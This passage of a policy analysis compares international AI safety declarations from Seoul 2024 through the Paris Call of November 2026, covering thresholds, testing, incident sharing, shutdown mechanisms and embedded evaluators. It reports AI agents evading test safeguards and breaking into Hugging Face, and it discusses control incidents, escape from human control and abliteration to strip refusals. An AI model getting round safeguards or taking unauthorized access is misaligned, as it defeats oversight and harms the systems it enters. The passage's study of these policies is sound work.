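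The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), the revised draft that EU officials circulated on 10 February, is almost identical to the final text, so nobody removed safety in a last-minute bargain.

| | Seoul ministers, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 27 | 58 | Nearly 90 |
| Safety | A section on severe risks, with examples | A general aim that AI be safe, and praise for earlier summits | Security and trust instead |
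| Developers | "Particular responsibility" for the safety of their systems | A note of their earlier commitments | Recognition of "industry-led voluntary measures" |
| Thresholds | Proposals due before Paris | Nothing | Nothing |

Companies made separate promises in the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Singh and colleagues count thirteen signatories. The Asia Group's *India's AI Trajectory* (2026) names most of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Cohere, and the Indian developers Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket.

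The companies promised to publish anonymised, aggregated information about how people use their systems, so that governments can study the effects on jobs and skills. They also promised to improve how they evaluate models in different languages and cultural settings, especially those that existing tests neglect. They may share the usage data directly or through international collaborations (Kumar, 2026, *What is the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments Framework?*).

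The usage data is due by the next summit, which Switzerland will host in Geneva in 2027, but the evaluations do not seem to have a deadline. The Asia Group expects companies to report progress through channels such as the Hiroshima framework.

The multilingual promise is more useful than English speakers may realize. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, point out that some languages with millions of speakers appear in only one set of tests. Translating an English test does not solve the problem, because a health test written for a country with little tuberculosis may leave out questions that Indian patients ask. Testing in more languages probably helps frontier safety too, since a model that refuses to write attack code in English might write it in another language. Bhatia and colleagues call the commitment "a massive step forward"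 but warn that it could become a box-ticking exercise unless companies publish detailed results and allow independent evaluation.

A company could keep both New Delhi promises without assessing whether its model can help make a weapon, setting a risk threshold, securing its weights or stopping when its safeguards fail. At least seven of the New Delhi signatories had already promised to do those things at Seoul, and nothing they signed in India cancels that. The Indian developers had not, and the summit was an obvious chance to ask them. *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that the New Delhi commitments made no overt mention of the earlier summits' efforts on risk.

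Stuart Russell, who has long campaigned for AI safety, called the commitments "not completely inconsequential" in Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026) and urged countries to build binding ones on top of them. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that people had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control in the corridors with more urgency than ever, but that none of it reached the official outcome. The official list in IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes* does, however, include a document called *AI and Child Safety*. None of the list's twelve titles refers to thresholds or severe frontier risks.

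### Why the thresholds disappeared

One possible explanation is that the science was not ready. The ministers acknowledged at Seoul that they needed more empirical data, and both the OECD's survey report and Anthropic's later trouble with its own capability levels support that view.

Unsettled science could justify a delay more easily than it could justify dropping the subject. The ministers had promised proposals, which could be provisional. Nine companies had published thresholds by the end of 2025 despite the same uncertainty, and the ministers' phrase about helping "non-state actors" get biological weapons was already close to the thresholds companies use. If measurement had been the only obstacle, the governments could have written in Paris that they needed another year.

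Changed priorities explain the silence better. Both the UK and the US had new governments by the Paris summit, and the new American administration was openly hostile to much of the earlier agenda. France and India, the next two hosts, had signed the promise at Seoul but wanted to talk about investment, access and public benefit. Nolan reports that some policymakers saw New Delhi as a natural continuation of a shift from governance to commerce that had begun in Paris.

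Governments still kept some interest in frontier risks. British and American testers continued to examine whether models could help with hacking and biological weapons, and the British institute helped organise the discussion of thresholds in Paris. Governments mainly changed what they were willing to put in a joint text.

This makes it tempting to accept the third explanation, that no government wanted binding limits on its own companies. The best evidence for it comes from the United States, home to most of the leading developers. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said in New Delhi a day before the declaration came out, "We totally reject global governance of AI." His government could still endorse the declaration because it required nothing of American companies. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Perrigo that frontier AI is so concentrated in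 the US, and to a lesser extent China, that other countries have little leverage to force a global conversation.

This claim does not hold for every government, however. Kenya and Rwanda had no leading developers to protect. The EU put thresholds into its own law, which applies to European companies as well as American ones. Shared thresholds would not have been legally binding in any case. The American export controls of June 2026 were much harsher than anything the ministers had in mind at Seoul. The US government was evidently willing to restrict American companies, but it did not want other governments to share the decision.

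The promise therefore most likely lapsed because the science was hard enough to make a delay look reasonable, the new hosts had other priorities, and the country whose agreement mattered most had turned against international oversight. The loose wording of 2024 also made it easy for governments to drop the promise without announcing that they were withdrawing.

### The case for the wider agenda

Supporters of the later summits do not see this as a loss. eTrade for all published an argument that Paris succeeded because it moved the debate from AI safety to innovation and the public good. Singh and colleagues make a fuller case for New Delhi. They argue that the early summits focused mostly on governing the most advanced models, while many countries have more pressing questions, such as who controls the computing power and whether AI will reach rural clinics and schools. Rules written only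 by the leading developers' countries could also entrench those developers' advantage.

The people AI serves badly are a real concern, and far more of them live outside the ten countries of the Seoul Declaration than inside. A country with too few doctors may well lose more from a health chatbot that misunderstands patients than from a risk that has not yet materialised. The New Delhi summit also produced some practical help, including the Global AI Impact Commons, a collection of projects with evidence of results. One of them is a courtroom tool from India that is now in trials in Africa. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an AI auditing start-up, liked the summit's slogan, "Welfare for all, Happiness of all", because it made welfare and happiness credible subjects for an AI summit.

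Widening the agenda may not have required dropping the earlier focus on safety. The Seoul ministers gave safety, innovation and inclusivity a section each, and African, Asian and Latin American governments signed all three. Countries without frontier developers also have good reason to want shared thresholds, because they can't regulate those developers at home and have fewer resources to recover from an attack.

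The New Delhi Declaration has little substance even on its own subjects. Nolan points out that the endorsers called for fairer access but avoided addressing the fact that the US and China control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure. The technology lawyer Mishi Choudhary told Perrigo that she was still waiting for discussions on "job eliminations, power infrastructure, and impact on artists". The usage data that companies promised may eventually help with the question of jobs.

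Singh and colleagues suggest that Switzerland use the 2027 summit to discuss an international scientific institution, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, that would independently audit AI models and give developing countries access to the tools. They think the leading AI countries have little appetite for a watchdog with powers like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency. In September 2026, seven months after New Delhi, the Call for Control nevertheless proposed an institution that would act on thresholds.

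## The Call for Control of September 2026: separate tasks for companies, governments and the UN

Norway and Finland brought thresholds back into an international text on 21 September 2026, as world leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) is barely a page long and carries 22 names, beginning with the two organisers, Norwegian prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre and Finnish president Alexander Stubb. The leaders wrote that capable AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorized access to real-world systems, as OpenAI's agents had in July when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They then set out three tasks:

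- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation by qualified evaluators with enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
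- UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

The leaders gave companies, governments and the UN separate lists of tasks, without ever using the word "responsibility". The participants at Bletchley had also given each kind of actor its own list in the Safety Testing statement.

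However, a call is weaker than a promise. At Seoul, companies promised to publish safety frameworks, so outsiders could later count how many had done so. In September 2026, the leaders called on companies that had signed nothing, on governments in general and on the UN's members. A signatory that shares no incident reports will look hypocritical, because it called on governments to share them, but it will not have broken a promise.

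### Who would make the testing mandatory?

Earlier declarations had mostly used the word "appropriate" to describe testing, so "mandatory" is a real change. But the leaders put "mandatory" in the list of tasks for companies and did not name any law.

Read literally, the Call for Control asked each company to impose the rule on itself. A developer could forbid its staff to release any model that outsiders had not tested. This would help somewhat, because a product team with a launch date could no longer skip the test. But a company can rewrite its own rules, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

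The leaders endorsed mandatory testing, which most people would take to mean testing required by law, but they did not ask governments for legislation, only for standards, transparency and wider access to expertise. This may have made the Call easier to sign, since a prime minister could endorse mandatory testing without promising a bill. The proposed institution could not require testing unless states gave it powers that the leaders did not mention.

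Any signatory could still legislate for its own market. A developer would probably accept a test to keep selling in Germany or Spain, but it might not offer the model in Iceland or Moldova. Common standards would help the smaller countries most, because a developer could then take one test for twenty markets. They would also partly address Meta's complaint about separate testers in every country.

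The break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test, so testing before deployment would not have prevented it. If companies test more without making their test environments more secure, they could cause more such incidents. A good safety protocol would cover how to contain a model during testing, but the leaders did not specifically ask for that.

### What governments could do with shared incident reports

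Suppose the hospital in the ransomware example is in Kenya, whose president, William Ruto, signed the Call. Kenya could tell the other signatories how the attackers got in, and Germany could warn its own hospitals the same week. Sharing this information would be useful even if no other country took part.

Kenya would find it harder to learn how the criminals had used the model. The developer's records might show that, but if the developer is American, neither it nor its home government has agreed to share them with Kenya. The leaders also did not define a serious safety incident or set a time limit for reporting one, so Kenya might report every attack in which criminals used a frontier model, while another signatory might report only fatal ones.

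### An institution that could call a meeting

Under the Call, states would meet once a model crossed a threshold. The ministers at Seoul had not specified who would have to act in that case.

For that to happen, somebody would first have to define the threshold, perhaps as the ability to break into a typical hospital network without expert help. Somebody would then have to detect that a model had crossed it. Developers are usually the ones who do this now, so the institution would need either its own testers or a rule requiring developers to report to it. "Enable verification" could mean sending inspectors into a company, or only publishing a method that governments can use to check each other's claims.

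The leaders also did not say what the states could decide once they met. The states might warn hospitals or ask the home government to delay the release. Even a meeting without powers would be better than the G7's four separate groups.

The UN already has one relevant body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. According to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026), the panel warned on the day of the Call that current safeguards are "unravelling". A scientific panel can tell governments that a risk is growing, but checking a particular company's model requires access that the company may not want to give.

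OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked for something similar at the G7 summit in June. Newsday reported that he wanted an "international forum" where countries could draw up guardrails for AI, and that he said safety should not be left to technology companies. The leaders who signed the Call went further by including verification and thresholds, but they asked UN members only to "explore" the idea. Members could meet that request by setting up a working group, even if it met only twice and recommended against an institution.

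| Question | Companies | Governments and regional organisations | UN members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | Companies in general | Governments in general | All member states, with none in the lead |
| What must they do? | Write safety protocols, test models, give outside evaluators access | Coordinate standards, share incident reports, widen access to evaluation | Explore an institution |
| By when? | Before deployment | No date beyond "now" | No date beyond "now" |
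| To what standard? | "Qualified" evaluators with "sufficient" access | Common standards still to come | No answer |
| Who checks? | Independent evaluators | No answer | No answer |
| What follows if they fail? | No answer | No answer | No answer |

The companies' column has the best answers, though few of the leaders who signed had any leading developers at home.

### Who signed and who stayed out

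The number of signatories depends on the date. At the launch on 21 September, 22 leaders from 20 countries had signed, including two from Finland and Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, according to *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). A day later, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries and the Commission in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. By 2 November, about 30 countries had signed a call on AI safety that is almost certainly this one, according to *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (Teraz.sk, 2026).

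Stanciuc also listed the AI powers that had not signed by 22 September: the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India. South Korea had not signed either. Of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments, only three had a home government on the launch list: Cohere in Canada, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. The United States and China had both backed the Bletchley Declaration, which asked for much less.

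France's absence was the most surprising, since Germany, Spain and the Netherlands had all signed. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reported on 23 September that France had still not joined, but noted that not signing is different from opposing. French opposition looks unlikely, because France convened the Security Council's meeting on AI that same day and in November signed the Paris Call for AI safety and security, which the Dutch government published as the "Paris Declaration". Japan and the United Kingdom also signed the Paris Call, and its signatories credited the Call for Control with helping to lay the groundwork for cooperation, according to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

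Most signatories of the Call are demanding restrictions on other countries' companies, which invites cynicism. A government with no frontier developer loses no tax revenue or jobs when a release is late, but it may well have hospitals, banks and power stations that an attacker with a frontier model could reach. It also has no good way to find out how dangerous the model is. If it lacks a testing institute, it has to rely on what the developer publishes or what the American and British testers choose to share. The leaders asked for trusted evaluation in every region to address this problem, and for countries such as Kenya, Moldova and South Africa, that may be the most useful line in the Call.

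These countries also have a reason not to ask for too much. The leaders wanted stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits", and they had seen in June how quickly an American order could cut off that access. Canada's Mark Carney, who responded to the order by demanding unhindered access to AI, signed the Call three months later. Wanting both access and oversight is consistent, but a developer facing a strict foreign test could decide it is easier to sell elsewhere.

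### The Security Council meeting of 23 September

Two days after the Call, the heads of three AI companies addressed the UN Security Council. The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026) gave the planned order of speakers. The scientist Yoshua Bengio, vice-chair of the UN panel, would go first, followed by Altman, then Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Hugging Face's Clément Delangue by video link. A test run by Altman's company had caused the July break-in at Hugging Face.

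Amodei told the council that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", and Altman that "we could lose control of the future to AI", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Both executives wanted countries to set safeguards through the council and ensure that no single company or country ends up with all the power. BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) describes wider warnings that AI systems could soon improve themselves and escape human control.

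Amodei made the most specific requests, asking governments to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models are capable of, and to establish common standards for testing and for dealing with misuse and loss of control. This is close to what the Call's signatories wanted from governments and the UN. It also shows how early the work is, because an institution can hardly verify that a model has crossed a threshold until someone has worked out how to measure it.

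The companies seem to have offered much less than they requested. Aguirre's summary of the meeting includes a call for better disclosure of incidents, and companies would have to do much of the disclosing. Otherwise, neither that summary nor ABC News' account records a new promise from any of the three companies, such as a date for sharing test results or a commitment to delay a release if the Security Council asked. Sharing incident reports would burden a company far less than pausing development alone, and the three did not need the council's permission to start.

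British foreign secretary Ed Miliband told the council that the executives themselves were saying "it cannot be left to them to prevent disaster". He promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, and to seek a single set of global standards. French foreign minister Jean-Noël Barrot compared the moment to the start of the atomic age and said that countries must regulate AI as they had the atom.

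The United States rejected this. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control were no reason to pause development "or to constrain it with new global governance structure". China's ambassador, Fu Cong, did not take up common controls in the remarks ABC News reported. He warned against an "us-vs.-them clique" in technology, criticised unnamed powers for seeking "digital hegemony", and urged countries to promote open-source models.

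Open models would help poorer countries because a government can download a model and test it without asking anyone. But they would make the Call's third task harder, because states that met after a threshold was crossed could not recall copies already downloaded.

The United States and China can each veto a Security Council resolution, so the council is very unlikely to create the institution while Washington objects. The General Assembly, where no country has a veto, could vote to set up a new body, but it could not require the United States or China to let that body examine their companies' models.

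### Too little or too much

The Future of Life Institute welcomed the week's speeches but thought them inadequate. Its president, Anthony Aguirre, wrote that the urgency "requires practical solutions" and listed four for every country to adopt immediately. Under his proposals, governments would license AI companies, which would have to guarantee before development and again before release that their systems are controllable and safe. Companies would be liable for significant harm, and their executives criminally liable. Governments would halt work on the most dangerous capabilities, particularly recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. They would also bar from their markets any company that cannot meet basic safety requirements.

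These demands answer the questions that the Call left open. The government makes testing mandatory, and a company that fails loses its licence, its customers or its chief executive. A country without developers could adopt most of them on its own. The guarantee is difficult because the British institute has always refused to declare any system "safe". If nobody can honestly give such a guarantee, a licensing law that requires one amounts to a ban on frontier models. Some of the institute's supporters might be content with a ban, but the word "licensing" suggests a different policy.

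Others openly asked for a ban. More than 60 civil society organisations and experts want a global moratorium on frontier AI, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. A moratorium would avoid the need to agree on how much hacking ability is too much. But everyone would give up the scientific and economic benefits of newer models for as long as it lasted, a far greater sacrifice than the Call requires. It would also depend even more than the Call on the United States and China taking part, since most frontier development would continue if only other countries paused.

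The American government objects to much milder ideas. In the week of the Call, President Donald Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, and in November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported. At the Security Council, Kratsios instead offered allies a share in the technology's benefits. The offer is attractive to a country that wants better hospitals, but it does not protect those hospitals from attack. After June 2026, allies also knew that Washington could withdraw the offer within days.

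### A deadline for somebody

UN Secretary-General António Guterres was already pressing for action before the Call. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI's Sam Altman to Brief UNSC Amid Growing Calls for AI Safeguards* (2026) reported an appeal for coordinated international action in mid-September, and a few days later Guterres urged "responsible pacing" of AI in a farewell address to the General Assembly. On 23 November, he called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

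This set the deadline that the Call lacked, but a secretary-general cannot make governments meet it. Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, so his successor will have to do most of the work of pressing governments to meet it. The Seoul ministers' deadline for thresholds passed with little notice, and the November 2027 deadline could easily pass the same way.

Norway will make following up the Call its main priority when it chairs digital cooperation among the Nordic and Baltic countries in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). On 12 November it also signed the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), under which the two countries' AI institutes will look at sharing best practice in testing. The ministers did not mention the Call and stated that the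 text creates no rights or obligations. But Britain will chair the G20, whose members include the United States and China. Norway will need a forum of that kind to make progress on an institution that those two governments have not agreed even to explore.

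## The Paris Call, November 2026: governments and companies sign one text

On 9 November 2026, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, heads of government and the chief executives of AI companies signed the same declaration. Governments and companies had not signed any of the earlier texts together. In the Bletchley Declaration, the Hiroshima code and the Call for Control, governments wrote about what companies should do, and at Seoul the companies made their promises in a separate document.

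French president Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting, and about 50 people took part, many of them by video. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) names Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Microsoft president Brad Smith and US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent among the participants. British prime minister Andy Burnham also joined the call, according to *PM call with President Macron of France* (10 Downing Street, 2026).

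The signatories wrote much of the declaration as a single "we". They reaffirmed their "common responsibility" for building safe AI and observed that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. These passages don't specify who is responsible for which part of the work. Readers have to find that in the three sets of promises that follow, on evaluating models, accountability, and warning each other about incidents.

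### Who signed

The published lists of signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies. Stanciuc and Scott's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the same numbers. The list Government.nl published on 10 November has nine states, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but nine companies, omitting the Japanese developer Sakana AI.

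The extra states were probably late additions, since the statement "remains open to new endorsements", according to the Canadian page. The missing company seems more likely to have been left off by mistake than to have withdrawn overnight. Together, the two lists include nine governments and ten companies.

Five of the ten companies had signed the Seoul commitments: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Cohere. The others are Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Hugging Face, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Synthesia makes software for making videos with AI presenters, and it may never train a model that counts as frontier. The signatories addressed their most specific promises to "developers of frontier models" without defining the term, so a company could sign and later argue that hardly any of those promises apply to it.

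Four civil society groups also backed the Call, according to the Prime Minister of Canada: LawZero (Yoshua Bengio's AI safety organisation), SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and the French foreign policy institute Ifri.

The wording varies slightly between versions. In those from Government.nl and the Élysée, the signatories agreed on the urgency of results in transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification. The Canadian version omits verification. The omission affects no promise, because the sentence is in the introduction, but one of the main doubts about the Call is whether anybody will verify anything.

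### Who commits and who only recognises

The signatories used verbs that commit them to very different degrees. A signatory that "recognises the need" for something has promised to do little beyond signing.

| Part | What it concerns | Who | How firmly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | A common framework for evaluating models and managing risk | Policy makers, researchers and developers | "Committed to establishing" |
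| Evaluation | Publishing non-sensitive findings; a shared repository | All signatories | "Agree" |
| Accountability | Strict compliance with safety standards | All signatories | "Commit to ensure" |
| Accountability | Laws that clarify who answers for large-scale damage | Policy makers | "Recognize the need" |
| Accountability | Disclosing capabilities, limitations and known risks | Frontier developers | "Commit" |
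| Accountability | Supporting independent evaluation | Frontier developers | "Commit", but only "where appropriate" |
| Accountability | Mechanisms for shutting models down | Frontier developers | "Commit", for operations within their control |
| Accountability | The removal of safeguards from models | Frontier developers | "Acknowledge the risk" |
| Accountability | Monitoring, red-teaming and protection for internal researchers | Frontier developers | "Recognize the importance" |
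| Accountability | Clear internal governance with independent oversight | Developers | "Committed to working on" |
| Alerts | Sharing information, reporting and early warning | Policy makers, researchers and developers | "Committed to" |
| Alerts | Agreeing how to classify incidents and sharing news of serious ones | All signatories | "Recognize the value" |
| Alerts | A mechanism for cooperation | All signatories | Recognise the value of "exploring whether" it would help |
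| Alerts | Safe channels for whistleblowers | Policy makers | "Commit" |

Governments alone made only one firm promise, on whistleblowers, while companies alone made more. Governments had also asked more of companies than of themselves at Bletchley, but this time the companies signed the text too.

The text lists researchers among those who commit, but its signatories were heads of government and chief executives, and nobody can sign for researchers in general. At most, the four civil society backers can speak for their own staff.

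### A common framework without a common limit

In the first part, the signatories promised to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards, tools and methods that keep up with the models. They want it to focus on dangerous misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on risks from models that act more independently or against their developers' intentions. Because the signatories included cyberattacks, which the Seoul ministers had left out of their examples of severe risks, the framework would clearly cover the model in the hospital example.

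The Paris Call did not mention thresholds. Once the framework exists, two companies could run the same hacking test, publish the results on the same form and then release their models at very different scores. This would still be an improvement, because outsiders currently struggle to compare even the companies' definitions of danger. But readers could tell which model was better at hacking and still not know whether either company should have released its model.

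The signatories also agreed to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which "could" include red-teaming protocols, benchmarking tools, risk assessments and stress test results. If the signatories took this seriously, the UK government's practice would change at least as much as the companies', because it will not even disclose which models its institute has received.

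However, the signatories did not say who decides what is sensitive, so presumably whoever ran the evaluation will. A developer will readily publish the finding that its model failed to get into a practice hospital network, but it is much more likely to keep a success private, even though hospitals would find that result much more useful. A reasonable solution is to publish the result and withhold the method. The British institute did roughly that in April 2026, when it reported how often Claude Mythos had finished a simulated attack.

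The signatories looked to the international network of AI safety institutes, which dropped "safety" from its name in 2025, for help with comparing results. They recognised its role in making methods and results more accessible to countries in different regions. Bahrain and Sierra Leone were not founding members, and a small country without its own institute has the most to gain from reading other people's tests. But the signatories gave nobody the job of running the repository or drafting the framework, the same mistake the Seoul ministers made with their thresholds.

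### "Strict compliance" with whose standards?

The second part opens with the principle that all actors in the "AI ecosystem" are responsible and accountable "based on their role". In the declaration's firmest sentence, the signatories then "commit to ensure strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that "competent national authorities" have established or recognised. Compliance is to last for the whole life of a model, with oversight by the authorities and independent evaluation by third parties.

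This seems like a big step, because the companies accepted oversight in Paris, whereas at Seoul they had promised to take their home governments' advice only "as appropriate". But the word "we" in the sentence is a problem because it gives governments and companies the same task, when governments set and enforce standards and companies have to meet them.

Suppose Norway requires developers to test their models on practice hospital networks before selling them in the country, and a company that signed the Call sells its model there without the test. The company has failed to comply, and Norway has failed to ensure compliance. The joint wording works rather well in this case because neither can use the other's failure as an excuse, much as under the UN Guiding Principles.

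If Norway has no such rule, the company has complied with every Norwegian standard, because there are none, and Norway has ensured that it did. Both have kept the promise, even though nobody has tested the model. The promise has force only where an authority has already set a standard, and no government promised in Paris to set one. The signatories agreed on the need for a "clear, understandable, and predictable regulatory framework", but only as something that the day's discussions had highlighted.

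They also left open which national authority is competent. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the obvious candidates are American, and the United States did not sign. Perhaps each country's authority is competent for its own market, so Britain could set a standard for any model sold there. But then a company could face conflicting demands from two authorities, as OpenAI and Anthropic might have in September 2026 if British testing had been compulsory.

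The signatories added that "clear incentives can be used" to encourage companies to put safety first. They did not give an example of one.

### What developers promised to disclose and switch off

Frontier developers committed to "disclose model capabilities, limitations, and known risks". This promise is stronger than it looks because it lacks the exception for commercial secrets that the companies at Seoul had insisted on. But the developers weakened it by not specifying whether they will disclose these things to the public or only to officials, and by setting no date. Google's critics could not prove in 2025 that its late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro broke a promise, and they would have the same difficulty under this one. Limiting disclosure to "known" risks also slightly favours developers that look less hard for them.

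Developers also committed to build "fail-safe mechanisms" for shutting down model operations, including during training and internal use. Covering internal use is an advance because the Seoul ministers had limited their frameworks to commercially or publicly available models, and a company may use its most capable model internally for months before outsiders can use it.

The developers promised to have fail-safe mechanisms but did not say what would make them use them. At Seoul, they had promised to stop developing or deploying a model if they could not keep its risks below a threshold. The examples they gave of fail-safe mechanisms are "restrictions, pauses or shutdowns", so a company might satisfy the clause by limiting a feature.

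The mechanisms also cover only operations "within their control". If the criminals in the hospital example rent access to the model from its developer, the developer can close their account the same day, but it can do nothing about a downloaded copy of an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights the developer has published. No honest company could promise more. The clause therefore protects the hospital least against open-weight models, which are the hardest to control and which Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs both publish.

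In a separate clause on open models, developers "acknowledge the risk" that people will remove or get around safeguards, for instance by "abliteration", altering a model's weights so that it no longer refuses requests. They also acknowledge the importance of addressing this risk while preserving the benefits of open-weight development for research, innovation and safety. The developers described the problem accurately but did not commit to any specific action. Hugging Face, which runs the best-known platform for sharing such models, might have offered to label the altered ones, for example.

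### Outside evaluation and the "existing practices"

The Paris Call covers independent evaluation in two places. The sentence on strict compliance includes it, without conditions, among the commitments all signatories make. In the developers' own list, companies will support evaluation by qualified outsiders "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company in a dispute would quote the developers' list, and would have a fair argument, since a specific clause usually counts for more than a general one.

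The two uses of "appropriate" are familiar, but "existing practices" is new and possibly more important, because it measures each company against its own current conduct.

Anthropic's existing practice is fairly demanding. On 15 October 2026, the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of the non-profit METR access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

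OpenAI followed in mid-November, a few days after the Paris signing. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it announced agreements with four organisations: METR again, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These arrangements should catch problems that an ordinary pre-release test would miss. A tester given a nearly finished model for a short period learns what that version can do, while someone with an employee's access can see how the company reached its decisions and which warnings it ignored. The right to publish without a veto is probably the most valuable term, because it lets the evaluator tell the public about a problem even when the company would rather keep it quiet.

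The comparison with bank examiners makes the arrangement look somewhat stronger than it is. A bank examiner works for a supervisor with legal powers, and the bank cannot dismiss the examiner after a bad report. METR's staff are at Anthropic because Anthropic invited them. OpenAI can only request a delay, but an assessor that hopes to keep its access may find the request hard to refuse. Much also depends on what the companies redact. It is sensible to remove a recipe for a pathogen, but redacting the name of the executive who overruled a safety team would defeat much of the arrangement's purpose.

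The Paris signatories could have applied the best of these terms to everyone, for example by promising that every frontier developer would admit at least one evaluator with a right to publish. Instead, they tied the promise to existing practices, which meant asking Anthropic to continue what it was doing and asking almost nothing of a company that admits no evaluators. A company might even use the phrase to justify ending an arrangement, since its existing practice would then have changed.

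The signatories may have had good reasons to leave the details alone, but those reasons don't explain why they set no minimum. Both schemes were only weeks old or about to begin, and nobody yet knew which terms worked. A company that has negotiated access with METR or a government institute would also not want a declaration to override the terms it agreed.

### Who pays when the damage is large

Policy makers "recognize the need" for laws that clarify who is responsible and accountable when AI causes large-scale damage. These laws are meant to protect the people affected, "including where harm crosses borders", and to give AI companies legal certainty.

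It is good to see the subject at all, since the Bletchley governments left it out. If the hospital in the ransomware example is in Sierra Leone and the developer is in California, the hospital currently has little idea which court to go to or what it would have to prove.

But governments have only recognised a need to clarify responsibilities. Nobody promised a law, and "clarify" could mean either more or less liability for developers. A statute making developers jointly liable for whatever criminals do with their models would clarify responsibilities, but so would one protecting certified developers from such claims, as Ball proposes. A cautious insurer and an aggressive start-up could therefore both support the clause while expecting different laws.

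The signatories also did not define "large-scale", so the clause might not cover a week of cancelled operations at one hospital, even if it were a disaster for the patients.

### Incident alerts

At the start of the third part, policy makers, researchers and developers commit to sharing information, reporting incidents and giving early warning. They call rapid alert systems "essential" for preventing risks from spreading. They want to build on existing arrangements for responding to incidents, especially in cybersecurity, where national teams already exchange warnings about new attacks.

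The details commit the signatories to much less. They "recognize the value" of strengthening existing reporting in order to agree on how to classify incidents and to share timely information about serious ones. They also recognize the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be". Governments could fulfil this by exploring the question and concluding that a mechanism would not help.

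The signatories got the range of events right. They want to share information about serious cyber incidents, "AI control incidents", in which a system acts outside its operators' control, and "material precursor signals of serious harm". The last phrase covers near misses. For example, if a developer found that criminals had spent a fortnight trying and failing to attack hospitals with its model, hospitals would want to know even though they would have nothing to report themselves.

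The Paris signatories also listed three routes for this information: between companies and governments, between governments, and between AI companies. The Call for Control had asked governments to share reports, but no American developer had agreed to anything. Now OpenAI and Anthropic have at least accepted that sharing with governments is worth strengthening. Laws that require companies to report incidents set deadlines, but the Paris signatories wrote only "timely", so a hospital in one of the nine countries still can't know whether a warning would reach it in an hour or in a month.

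### Whistleblowers and the OpenAI dismissals

Policy makers made only one firm promise of their own, at the end of the third part. They will offer "secure and confidential channels" for employees and others to raise reasonable concerns about systemic risks "without fear of legal or professional retaliation".

On 9 October, exactly a month before the signing, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI and the researchers disagree about why, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

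OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, the outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three also said they feared that OpenAI's way of communicating about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

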